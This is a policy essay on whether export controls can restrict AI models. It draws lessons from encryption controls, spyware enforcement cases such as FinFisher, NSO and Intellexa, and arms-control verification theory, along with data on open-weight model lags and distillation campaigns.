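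Their explanation starts with how companies build software. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed a product it could export. Nobody buys a computer system for its security, and security works best when engineers design it in from the start. A separate, stronger version for Americans would have been expensive, would still have had to work with the foreign version, and would have shown foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Most companies therefore sold the weak version to everyone, and few customers looked for an add-on.

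This suited the intelligence agencies. When few people encrypt, an encrypted message stands out and an agency knows to record it. A Swiss company that bought a good British product could protect its messages, but doing so drew attention to them. The agencies wanted to keep strong encryption from becoming the default, and the 805 foreign products did little to make it so.

By this measure, the delay in the 1990s was substantial. PGP was free from 1991, but American companies could not generally export strong encryption in ordinary products until January 2000. For almost nine years, most people went without encryption, although those who cared about it could get it. Diffie and Landau attribute the delay not only to the controls but also to the technical difficulty of building encryption into communication systems and the weak market for it. The controls had succeeded easily in their first forty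 years because hardly anyone outside governments wanted to buy encryption.

The NSA benefited whenever an average user did not bother to encrypt. But a government that restricts a model's hacking abilities is worried about attackers who are motivated enough to look for a capable model, and they need to download one only once. The history of encryption controls therefore supports controls meant to slow casual misuse more than controls meant to stop motivated attackers.

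### How far open-weight models trail

For AI models, it is fairly easy to measure how long it takes before anyone can download a model that matches a closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on an overall index to when the open model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3, because the lag grows daily until a better open model appears. Earlier lags at release were 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026, which show no clear trend.

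Other researchers have used different tests. Epoch AI averages the gap over time on its own capability index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. The main measurements for hacking come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI.

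| Test | Source | Open models trail by |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index, average from January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |
| Hacking, open models released January to September 2025 | AISI | 6 to 10 months |
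| Hacking, mid-2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | Barry | 6 to 7 months |

Results on private benchmarks are probably closer than public ones to what a user would notice on a new problem, because developers can tune a model to a public test, and the test's questions can end up in the training data. That suggests the shortest lag estimates are somewhat too low.

AISI's estimate of how far the Chinese model GLM-5.2 lags in hacking depends on the test. On 70 short tasks, such as analyzing a compiled program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind.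 The simulated network also had no defenders, so neither test shows how the models would do against a well-protected company.

These measurements can be used to estimate how long the June order could have been useful. The day after Commerce issued it, the Chinese company Z.ai began offering GLM-5.2 to its subscribers (Lambert, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*). AISI found that GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models at hacking, so people who lost Fable 5 had a weaker foreign substitute. Raschka's figures imply that Kimi K3.1 Pro, when Moonshot released its weights, scored higher overall than Fable 5. Even if Commerce had never lifted the order, it would have kept Fable 5's general level of ability from foreigners for at most 145 days. It might have kept Fable 5's hacking abilities from them for longer, because open models are further behind in hacking and Moonshot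 had removed some hacking data.

Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A control can use some of that extra time only if it applies before release.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar models without safeguards. A few months could be valuable if defenders use them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Once open models can do this, software companies have to get fixes to users within days, as well as find flaws early.

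The lag between open and closed models may persist. Interconnects AI, Lambert's newsletter, argues that closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". A government that wants its own companies to stay ahead may be satisfied with a permanent lead of five months. But if it fears a particular ability, such as writing exploits for a hospital's software, that lead only delays the ability becoming public by five months.

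### Copying through a model's answers

Distillation can shorten the delay a control causes. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the companies concentrated on Claude's best abilities, such as programming and using software tools. DeepSeek also reportedly had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which is useful for training a model to reason.

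Anthropic did not offer Claude commercially in China. The companies went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One reseller had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with other customers' ordinary ones. Any export control on hosted access would face the same problem, because the companies most likely to copy the model were already barred from it, and a license requirement would not have made their false accounts easier to recognize.

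Copying can also begin almost immediately. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Also in February, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude, and it attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). At the end of that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

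The US government backed the companies. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six firms and said distillation was the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and made their development significantly faster and cheaper.

Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, dismissed the accusations as an attempt to "kick away the ladder". *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, reports this remark and his claim that the whole industry uses distillation. The claim is true, and Anthropic says so too, but it does not answer the charge that companies used false accounts to distill a competitor's model.

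The more important uncertainty is how much time the copying saved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure this for China's AI industry as a whole. If each of the 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the total would be about 300 billion tokens, or 2% of the text Meta used to train Llama 3.1. A company could not train a leading model from scratch on that, but it could use the answers to improve a model it had already built. In later training, a small amount of very good material can make a large difference. Distillation therefore seems to save time in the last stage of development, mainly for companies that can complete the earlier stages themselves.

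Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale also requires advanced chips, so restricting chips slows it down. That is plausible, but Anthropic has long supported chip controls, and it does not say how many chips distillation requires. If distillation takes far fewer chips than training a leading model independently, chip controls would slow it much less than they slow original development.

Developers have responded with stricter identity checks, shared warnings and programs that look for suspicious patterns. These measures help against companies that question the model directly. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that a second method is harder to counter, in which a company buys conversations that other people have had with the model. The people asking the questions are normal customers, so their activity doesn't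 look suspicious to the developer.

The surest protection against copying is not to offer the model. Nobody can distill a model without seeing its answers, so limiting access to the company itself, or to a few dozen approved organizations, delays copying far more than restricting customers by nationality, but it also keeps the model from most defenders.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who takes the weights gets the whole model at once, without having to train it. Moving the file is fairly easy. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters. If each takes up one byte, the file is 671 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in an hour and a half. One defense is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At ten megabits per second, the same theft would take more than six days, which gives security staff a better chance to notice.

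Such a limit would not stop an employee from walking out with a disk, and developers have to give some staff and machines access to the weights to run the model. Each additional data center that serves customers is another place where they have to protect the weights.

The time until theft is the hardest of the three intervals to estimate. Rival models appear in public, and distillation leaves records of requests, but an intelligence service that had stolen weights would have strong reasons to keep quiet and run them on its own machines. A lack of reported thefts therefore does not prove that the weights are safe. If a government doesn't know whether somebody already has a copy, it can't be confident that a control has delayed others by a year.

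Export law has done little to prevent the theft of model weights. The security conditions in the January 2025 entry might have helped, but the Commerce Department never enforced them. A general ban on exporting weights would add little protection, because a thief would ignore the license requirement. The policy paper *Beyond Export Controls* (NSPC Batten, 2025) proposes a registry to track weights derived from American research. The registry might help investigators trace an openly distributed copy, but not one that a thief kept private.

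### Does the cost of training make a difference?

One programmer wrote the first version of PGP, and people with the right training could write an equally good program from published research. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and a skilled team, so no individual can do it. Fewer people can therefore build an equivalent model, which is the best reason to expect a control on weights to stay effective longer than the controls on encryption did.

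But the cost is falling, partly because developers need less and less computing power to reach the same ability. Epoch AI's estimates for three models show how much the computing power can differ. The three are about equal in ability, given that Epoch's index scores are uncertain by several points.

| Model | Release | Score | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 147 | 5 × 10^26 |
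| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 150 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 148 | 5.8 × 10^24 |

Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months after Grok 4 and used about one eighty-sixth as much computing. Grok 4 seems to have used an unusually large amount, so GPT-5 is the fairer comparison. GPT-5 used about eleven times as much as Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI calls its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5, both closed models, speculative.

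Headlines about cost can exaggerate the change. NSPC Batten cites an estimate of $5.6 million for training DeepSeek-R1, using just under 2.8 million hours of chip time. That is about $2 an hour, roughly the cost of renting the chips. A newcomer would have needed more than $5.6 million to do the same, because the estimate leaves out staff, failed experiments and the chips DeepSeek's parent company already owned, including 10,000 it had acquired by 2020.

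Followers may also save money by using the leaders' models. If Moonshot and others improved their models with answers from Claude or GPT, American companies paid for part of the ability that looks cheap in the table. Anthropic says that people who overlook this wrongly conclude that chip controls have failed. It has a point, though the size of the effect is unknown. If American companies stopped distillation, followers would need more time and money, but they would still benefit from published research and cheaper training.

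Few organizations can afford to build a leading model, but once a single company outside the control publishes its weights, everyone else can download them without paying for the training. In this respect weights are much like PGP. But a government would have far fewer developers to persuade or stop than it did with encryption. Perhaps a dozen companies develop leading AI models, nearly all in the United States and China, while hundreds of companies in 35 countries developed encryption products in 1999.

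Raschka's ranking suggests that few countries can yet build open-weight models close to the best closed ones, though people who expect the delay to vanish often say that several can. On December 3, the best open-weight model in the ranking was Chinese and 93 days behind the best closed models. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights and nobody took their place, the public would be about six months behind instead of three. Defenders would then have nearly twice as long to prepare, but that depends on decisions by the Chinese government and Chinese companies.

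## Enforcement against spyware sellers and exploit traders

An export control works only if people obey it or somebody catches those who don't. In the spyware trade, those who caught violators were mostly journalists, campaigners, hackers and one large technology company. Governments usually acted later, sometimes by several years, and often under laws unrelated to exports.

### Italy and Germany under the same rule

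The 2013 Wassenaar entry took effect in the European Union in 2015. From then on, Hacking Team in Italy and FinFisher in Germany needed a license to sell their spyware outside the EU. But each member state issues its own licenses, and Italy and Germany took opposite approaches.

In March 2014, a campaign group sent Italian officials evidence from Citizen Lab that Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt were using Hacking Team's spyware. The group asked the Ministry of Economic Development to act on its own initiative to restrict the company's exports, according to Privacy International's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities*. On April 3, 2015, the ministry instead gave Hacking Team a global license. The license covered 46 countries and let the company sell to any of them without further approval, according to Help Net Security's *Hacking Team’s global export license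 revoked*. The countries included Egypt, Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan.

Later that year hackers broke into Hacking Team's server and published its emails, exploits and source code. Softpedia complained that the authorities still did not investigate the company, but noted that the license covered it legally. A license this broad makes the company harder to prosecute later, because evidence that it sold spyware to Egypt only shows a sale the government had approved.

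The ministry revoked Hacking Team's global export license at the end of March 2016, two years before it was due to expire, according to Security Affairs' *Italian Government revoked Hacking Team ’s global export license*. The company could still sell inside the EU but needed permission for each sale outside it. Privacy International pointed to the torture and killing of Giulio Regeni, an Italian graduate student, in Egypt early that year, which had damaged relations between Italy and Egypt. That may explain the timing better than the leak, which was already months old.

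Germany was much stricter on paper. It had issued no export licenses for surveillance software since 2015, according to *After criminal complaint by civil society organizations* (2023), published by the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR). Yet new versions of FinFisher's spyware kept appearing in Egypt, Myanmar and Turkey. ECCHR was one of four groups that asked prosecutors in Munich to investigate.

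The groups had a lead from the summer of 2017, when the spyware appeared on a fake copy of a Turkish opposition campaign website, disguised as an app for demonstrators. Their *Criminal complaint* (2019) accused managers of FinFisher and related companies of breaking Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Act. Investigations by reporters at several German news organizations also helped prompt the official inquiry, according to DW's *German prosecutors investigate spyware maker* (2019).

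Investigators searched FinFisher's offices in October 2020 and later seized its accounts. The company filed for insolvency in March 2022. In May 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers over a contract with Turkey's intelligence service. Bloomberg's *Four Accused of Violating German Law in Turkish Spyware Deal* (2023) dates the contract to January 2015 and values it at €5.04 million. Prosecutors said the managers never applied for a license and tried to avoid detection, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Germany Charges Spyware Firm With Violating Dual-Use Export Controls* (2023). Duane Morris' *Germany* (2023) reports that prosecutors worked with authorities in Sweden, Cyprus, Malaysia, Bulgaria and Romania, and also alleged that someone had falsified export papers to hide the destination.

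More than eight years passed between the contract and the charges, and no conviction had followed by early 2026. The searches and seizures put FinFisher out of business long before any court could decide whether its managers had broken the law. That was a success for the campaigners, but the same measures would have put an innocent company out of business too.

The control list entry was still useful, because without it the sale might not have been a crime. To convict the managers of intentionally exporting without a license, prosecutors don't have to prove that Turkey used the spyware against its opposition, or that the managers knew it would.

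### Uneven licensing and companies that move

Other governments could not have stopped Italy from issuing its license. Members of COCOM, the Cold War export control committee, could formally review and block each other's sales. Ruohonen and Kimppa explain that the Wassenaar Arrangement dropped this system and left enforcement to each state.

The EU revised its dual-use regulation in 2021 and gave human rights more weight, though less than some reformers had wanted. Member states still make the licensing decisions. Korzak (2025), in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, argues that the controls can only be effective to the extent that states apply them uniformly, and wants governments to collect and publish data on applications, approvals and refusals. Even with that data, a low number of approvals would be hard to interpret. Germany's zero approvals could mean that officials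 refused every application, that companies gave up the business, or that companies kept selling without applying for a licence, as prosecutors say FinFisher did.

Uneven rules also give companies a reason to move. Korzak notes that a spyware firm can easily avoid a license requirement by moving its offices and operations to another country. Israel has a large spyware industry but is not a Wassenaar member. It has adopted similar controls in its own law, though its rules on intrusion software are less strict than the 2013 text.

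Export controls also do little about governments that use spyware at home. In 2021 journalists revealed that several EU states had apparently bought Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, without triggering any export control procedure. A European Parliament committee concluded in 2023 that several governments had used it in violation of EU law.

### NSO Group

Because the United States had no control over NSO Group's sales, it restricted what the company could buy from American suppliers. In November 2021 the Commerce Department added NSO to the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive American exports. It acted after numerous reports of misuse, according to *United States Makes Efforts to Curb Misuse of Surveillance Technology* (2022). The official reason, according to ITPro's *US sanctions Israeli NSO Group for selling spyware*, was that NSO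 had supplied governments with spyware they used against officials, journalists, activists and embassy workers. Candiru, another Israeli spyware company, was added to the list for the same reason.

Officials can impose a listing quickly because they do not have to prove a crime in court. They can also reverse it fairly easily. NSO later appointed David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel and once Donald Trump's bankruptcy lawyer, as its chairman. Tech Policy Press reports that Friedman promised to use his ties to the administration to win American police forces as customers, which would depend on getting NSO off the list. NSO was apparently still under restrictions in June 2026, when a Citizen Lab researcher said the company was making a good argument for why it should "stay sanctioned".

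A listed company may also try to do business through a sister company. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed firms, but suspended it that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until January 10, 2027.

WhatsApp did more direct damage to NSO by suing it for using the messaging service to target about 1,400 people with Pegasus in 2019. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, WhatsApp relied on the main federal law against hacking, a similar California law and its own terms of service. It won on liability in late 2024, and a jury then awarded it $167 million in punitive damages. In October 2025, Judge Phyllis Hamilton found that sum excessive and reduced it to $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop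 Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*).

She also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. NSO had warned that this could "force NSO out of business", so the ban probably matters more to it than the money. NSO's appeal was still pending in May 2026 (Committee to Protect Journalists, *CPJ, partners file amicus brief to protect encryption from Pegasus spyware*, 2026).

The ban has been hard to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp accused NSO of violating it and asked Hamilton to hold the company in contempt. A security engineer at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had found 23 new accounts that resembled earlier NSO test accounts in how they were registered, the devices they used and the servers they contacted. WhatsApp did not explain exactly how he had found them, because NSO could have used the details to hide better next time.

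Hamilton refused the request in October. In her view, WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" by limiting the detail in its evidence (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Digital rights advocates replied that disclosing more detail would teach spyware makers and intelligence services how to avoid detection. Apple had dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in 2024 over a similar concern. The advocates are right about the danger, but it is also hard for a company to defend itself against evidence that its accuser won't explain.

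Individual victims have had even less success. Journalists at El Faro, a news organization in El Salvador, sued NSO in California in November 2022 over at least 226 Pegasus attacks against them. One judge dismissed the case in 2024 as "entirely foreign", but an appeals court revived it. A second judge dismissed it on September 30, 2026, again because it did not belong in a California court. The journalists plan to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* (2026). WhatsApp is a California company with its own security investigators, and it could show that NSO had misused its systems. The people whose phones NSO's customers searched suffered more than WhatsApp did but had a weaker claim to sue in California.

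### Intellexa

In Greece, journalists at Reporters United and inside.story helped uncover the use of Intellexa's Predator spyware against dozens of reporters, politicians and business people. The scandal broke in 2022. In February 2026 an Athens court convicted Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, along with two other senior company figures and a Greek businessman linked to the firm that had bought the spyware.

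The offenses were unlawful access to information systems, interference with personal data and violation of the confidentiality of communications. *Predatorgate*, from the European digital rights network EDRi, calls these the first criminal convictions of spyware executives in the EU. The court added up the penalties for each target to a total of 126 years and eight months. Because the offenses are misdemeanors, no defendant can serve more than eight years. The court suspended the sentences pending appeal. Dilian says his group supplied only authorized government agencies, which chose their own targets without its knowledge.

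The trial did not settle who ordered the surveillance. The Greek government and its secret services deny involvement, and the Supreme Court cleared state officials in 2024. Prosecutors did not need export law to convict the sellers, but an export license would have strengthened the defendants' main excuse, that they sold only to governments.

### Peter Williams

Peter Williams worked for Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defense contractor L3Harris. Trenchant sells exploits to the US government and its close allies. In April 2022 Williams opened an email account under the name "John Taylor" and offered one of the company's exploits to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. Over the next three years he sold the broker eight stolen components. One contract promised him $2 million.

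He copied the code from Trenchant's isolated internal networks onto a portable drive. At home he removed anything that pointed to him or the company, then sent the code to the buyer in encrypted form. The theft triggered no security alerts. Trenchant learned of it only in October 2024, two and a half years after the first sale, when the FBI told it that a foreign broker had some of the company's tools.

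That same month Williams became Trenchant's general manager, and the company had him oversee the employee who was investigating the leak. According to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, the inquiry concluded that the secure network was intact, except that a former employee had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet. Trenchant fired one of Williams's subordinates, who says he stole nothing. Williams kept selling, and in June 2025 he agreed to supply another exploit for $500,000. Days later he met with FBI agents and told them the thief had most likely used an external drive. When they confronted him with their evidence that summer, he confessed.

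In February 2026 a federal judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. He was later ordered to pay a total of $11.3 million, well below the $35 million prosecutors had sought. On the day of the sentencing, the government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner and several associates, including companies in the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan. According to Baker McKenzie, these were the first sanctions under a law against stealing American trade secrets. The sanctions could not recover the exploits, some of which the broker had already resold to at least one other buyer.

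Williams pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, not to exporting without a license, though a lawyer from the Justice Department's export control section worked on the case, according to the department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. An export charge based on the intrusion software entry could have failed because, under BIS's guidance, an exploit by itself is not a controlled item, although other rules on military items or on Russia might have applied. The theft charge was simpler because prosecutors had to show only that the code was a valuable secret and that Williams took it. But that charge would not work against a company that sold its own exploits to Russia.

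### Did licensing catch anyone?

| Case | Who brought it to light | Law used | How long it took | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team | Citizen Lab, campaigners and hackers | Italian export licensing | 2 years from the warning letter to revocation | Lost its global license |
| FinFisher | Journalists and campaigners | German foreign trade law | Almost 4 years from complaint to charges | Insolvent, no conviction by early 2026 |
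| NSO, Entity List | Public reports of misuse | US export controls | About 2 years from the WhatsApp attacks | Needs licenses for American exports |
| NSO, WhatsApp lawsuit | WhatsApp | Anti-hacking laws and terms of service | About 6 years from the attacks to the ban | $4 million in punitive damages and a ban, under appeal |
| Intellexa | Journalists | Greek privacy and hacking laws | Under 4 years from the scandal to the verdict | Four convictions, under appeal |
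| Peter Williams | FBI | Trade secret law | 16 months from the FBI's warning to the sentence | 87 months in prison |

No licensing office uncovered any of these sales. This supports the view that control lists rarely catch anyone, and that violators are mostly caught through leaks, outside researchers and private lawsuits. The system relies on exporters to apply, so officials learn only about the companies that do, and prosecutors say FinFisher never applied.

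The cases in the table are good evidence that licensing detects little, but they are a poor way to judge deterrence because they leave out every sale that a license requirement prevented. A company that read the rule and turned down a Turkish customer, for example, would not appear there.

A more favorable view is that licensing creates duties and records that governments can use once someone else has discovered a problem. In the FinFisher case, journalists and campaigners found the spyware, the license requirement made the sale a possible crime, and the allegedly falsified papers could help prove that the managers acted deliberately. In Italy, officials could revoke Hacking Team's general permission in one step because they had granted it.

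But the same Italian license had protected the company for a year. The WhatsApp judgment, the Greek convictions and the Williams sentence would all have been possible even if no government had put intrusion software on a control list. Licensing helped after the fact in about half of these cases, and most where the government had not already approved the sale. A regulator that wants the option of acting later should therefore license sales to particular customers rather than approve 46 countries at once.

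### Enforcement against AI developers and thieves

Leading AI developers are much easier to find than spyware sellers. They are few, have well-known offices and depend on large data centers, so they cannot easily close down and reopen under another name. When the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, the company shut off two models within hours. By contrast, prosecutors needed help from five other countries to investigate FinFisher.

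A government may know where a company is and still not act against it. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Diplomacy may also have been the obstacle in Italy before its relations with Egypt soured.

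Stolen model weights would be much harder to trace than spyware. Spyware has to run on its victims' phones, where a researcher can find a copy and compare it with others. Stolen weights can stay on the thief's machines, and a victim who finds an exploit written with them probably can't tell which model wrote it.

The Williams case is the closest comparison to a theft of model weights, and it suggests that such a theft could go unnoticed for years. The FBI got its lead because a broker was passing the tools around. An intelligence service that stole weights for its own use would have no reason to share them.

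Williams also had to keep dealing with his buyer. An exploit stops working when the software's maker fixes the flaw, so his contracts included payments for updates and support, at $10,000 a month in one case. Each payment and message gave investigators another chance to find him. Model weights don't stop working in this way, so a thief could hand them over once and never contact the buyer again. Late discovery is also more harmful when weights are stolen, because a company that learns of a stolen exploit can ask the software's maker to fix the flaw, but nobody can disable a stolen copy of a model.

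If investigators did identify whoever stole the weights, prosecutors would have little trouble finding a charge. Weights that a company keeps private are clearly trade secrets, so they would not need to be on an export control list. The more practical lesson for developers is that no one with access to the weights, however senior, should be involved in investigating a leak.

Companies that copy a model through its answers present a problem more like WhatsApp's. An AI developer could sue them for breaking its terms of service, and it would probably identify them much as WhatsApp did, from patterns in their account registrations and networks. It would then have to choose between revealing its methods and risking defeat. The standard of proof for contempt is higher than in an ordinary civil case, so a first lawsuit might need less detail than WhatsApp's contempt request did. Courts can also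 hear sensitive evidence in private. The judge in the Williams case closed part of the sentencing hearing over the objection of Williams's lawyer, who said the defense had too little chance to question the company's claims about its losses.

Violations by AI developers themselves would be the hardest for outsiders to detect. Citizen Lab could study an infected phone without FinFisher's permission, but when a developer gives a forbidden customer access to a hosted model, most of the evidence is in the developer's logs. An employee might leak them, as hackers leaked Hacking Team's emails, but a regulator can't count on that. A license that required the developer to keep those logs and let officials inspect them would therefore be more useful for AI than it was for spyware.

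## Agreements between states and the problem of verification

A government that suspects a company on its own territory can search its offices and seize its records, but it can't do that to another government. If two states agree to limit hacking tools or AI models, each needs some other way to check that the other is complying, a process arms control negotiators call verification.

### Possession, development, transfer and use

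The European Leadership Network's *Cyber arms control* (2020) emphasizes that the difficulty of verification depends on what the states want to control. An agreement about code could restrict possessing, making, transferring or using it.

A ban on possession is the hardest kind to verify because an exploit is a small file that can be stored on any disk. A state could delete one copy in front of inspectors and keep another, and even an honest state cannot prove that it kept none.

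Unlike counting missiles, inspecting a zero-day exploit also makes it less useful to the state that holds it. The inspector learns what the flaw is, and the inspector's government could have it fixed or start using it. A state that honestly declared its exploits would therefore lose ones it could have kept by hiding them.

Developing intrusion software leaves few outward signs. People who write exploits for an army use the same computers and programs as people who test a bank's defenses, and often have the same training. Transfers are no easier to see, because the code is sent over a network. A state can use export controls to police its own companies, but not to find out what another state lets its companies sell or sends directly to an ally.

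Use is the easiest to observe because an attack can leave traces on the victim's machines. That is how Citizen Lab found so much spyware. But these traces come after the damage has happened, the victim may take months to notice them, and the attacker can deny responsibility.

### Why inspections are hard to agree on

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) presents a mathematical model of a more general form of these problems. Two states would both be better off if they agreed not to arm and saved the money. One might cheat, so the other wants to monitor it. But monitoring can also reveal where the monitored state's bases are and how to attack them. An agreement is possible only if monitoring reveals enough to deter cheating but not so much that it endangers the monitored state.

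In the simplest case, the monitoring state relies on its own spies and satellites. If we leave out a small discount for delay, an agreement can hold when

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds before the other side can react, and d is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by having an agreement, G is what the cheater gains by becoming armed, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward for complying multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the incentive to cheat.

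Suppose p is 10%, S is 30, G is 120 and k is 2. The temptation is 12 − 2 = 10, and the agreement holds if d is at least 26%. The states need inspections to raise d only if spies and satellites can't reach that level. If they do need inspections, they also have to worry about what else the inspectors will see.

Two of the model's assumptions fail for code, and both failures make cheating harder to deter. First, the model assumes that a state that has armed successfully will reveal it to bargain from strength. A state with a new exploit would keep it secret, since revealing it would ruin it, and could use it while still collecting the benefits of the agreement. In the example, that raises the necessary chance of detection from 26% to 33%. Second, the model assumes that arming is slow, but a file can be copied quickly. If p were 50%, the temptation to cheat would be 58 and the most a cheater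 could lose would be 30, so even certain detection would not be enough.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq no longer had banned weapons, but it obstructed inspectors because it feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the wars, Britain refused the inspections that a broad limit on arms would have required. The powers did limit large warships, which spies could count from outside the shipyards.

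The best example of a way around the problem is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up land-based intermediate-range missiles. These missiles traveled on mobile launchers that satellites could miss, so the Americans at first asked for inspections at any time and place. They then realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American stealth and radar technology. They later proposed intrusive inspections at only one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the Americans judged that they would catch enough.

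A neutral inspector could help too, by reporting only whether a state had complied. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and the United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspectorate in Iraq. Better sensors reduce the need for inspections.

### Technologies that resist arms control

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 military technologies by two properties that affect how easily agreements can limit them. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector might learn.

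| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with several ways to monitor them | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognize** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

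Nuclear inspectors need close access because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. States accept this partly because a nuclear plant reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that require equally close inspection, but where inspection would reveal too much about the rest of a state's military. The one agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

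The military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so the United States stopped demanding inspections. Anti-satellite weapons became harder to distinguish from civilian spacecraft, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite could also sabotage one. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

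The pattern is suggestive but rests on few cases. Only two technologies fall in the most favorable group and only five in the dead zone, one of which is motor vehicles. States may also fail to agree because they want the weapon, and the effect of that motive is hard to separate from the effect of difficulty in verifying compliance.

*Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) gives several reasons why states have not agreed to limit cyber weapons. States can't count each other's arsenals, because anyone can make more copies and a tool built for one target may be useless against another. Techniques change so quickly that a treaty could be out of date by the time states sign it. Since people can write malicious software almost anywhere, inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks, where they would find flaws that their own side could exploit.

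Spying on the other state's networks can't replace inspection. A satellite takes pictures from a distance, but checking a computer remotely requires breaking into it. The state that discovers the intruder can't tell whether the purpose is to verify an agreement or prepare an attack, so a treaty meant to calm relations could make a crisis more likely.

Enforcement would be difficult even after a state discovered a violation. That state would have to convince the other parties of who was responsible, possibly by revealing its own methods, and a punishment that came a year later would deter less than a prompt one.

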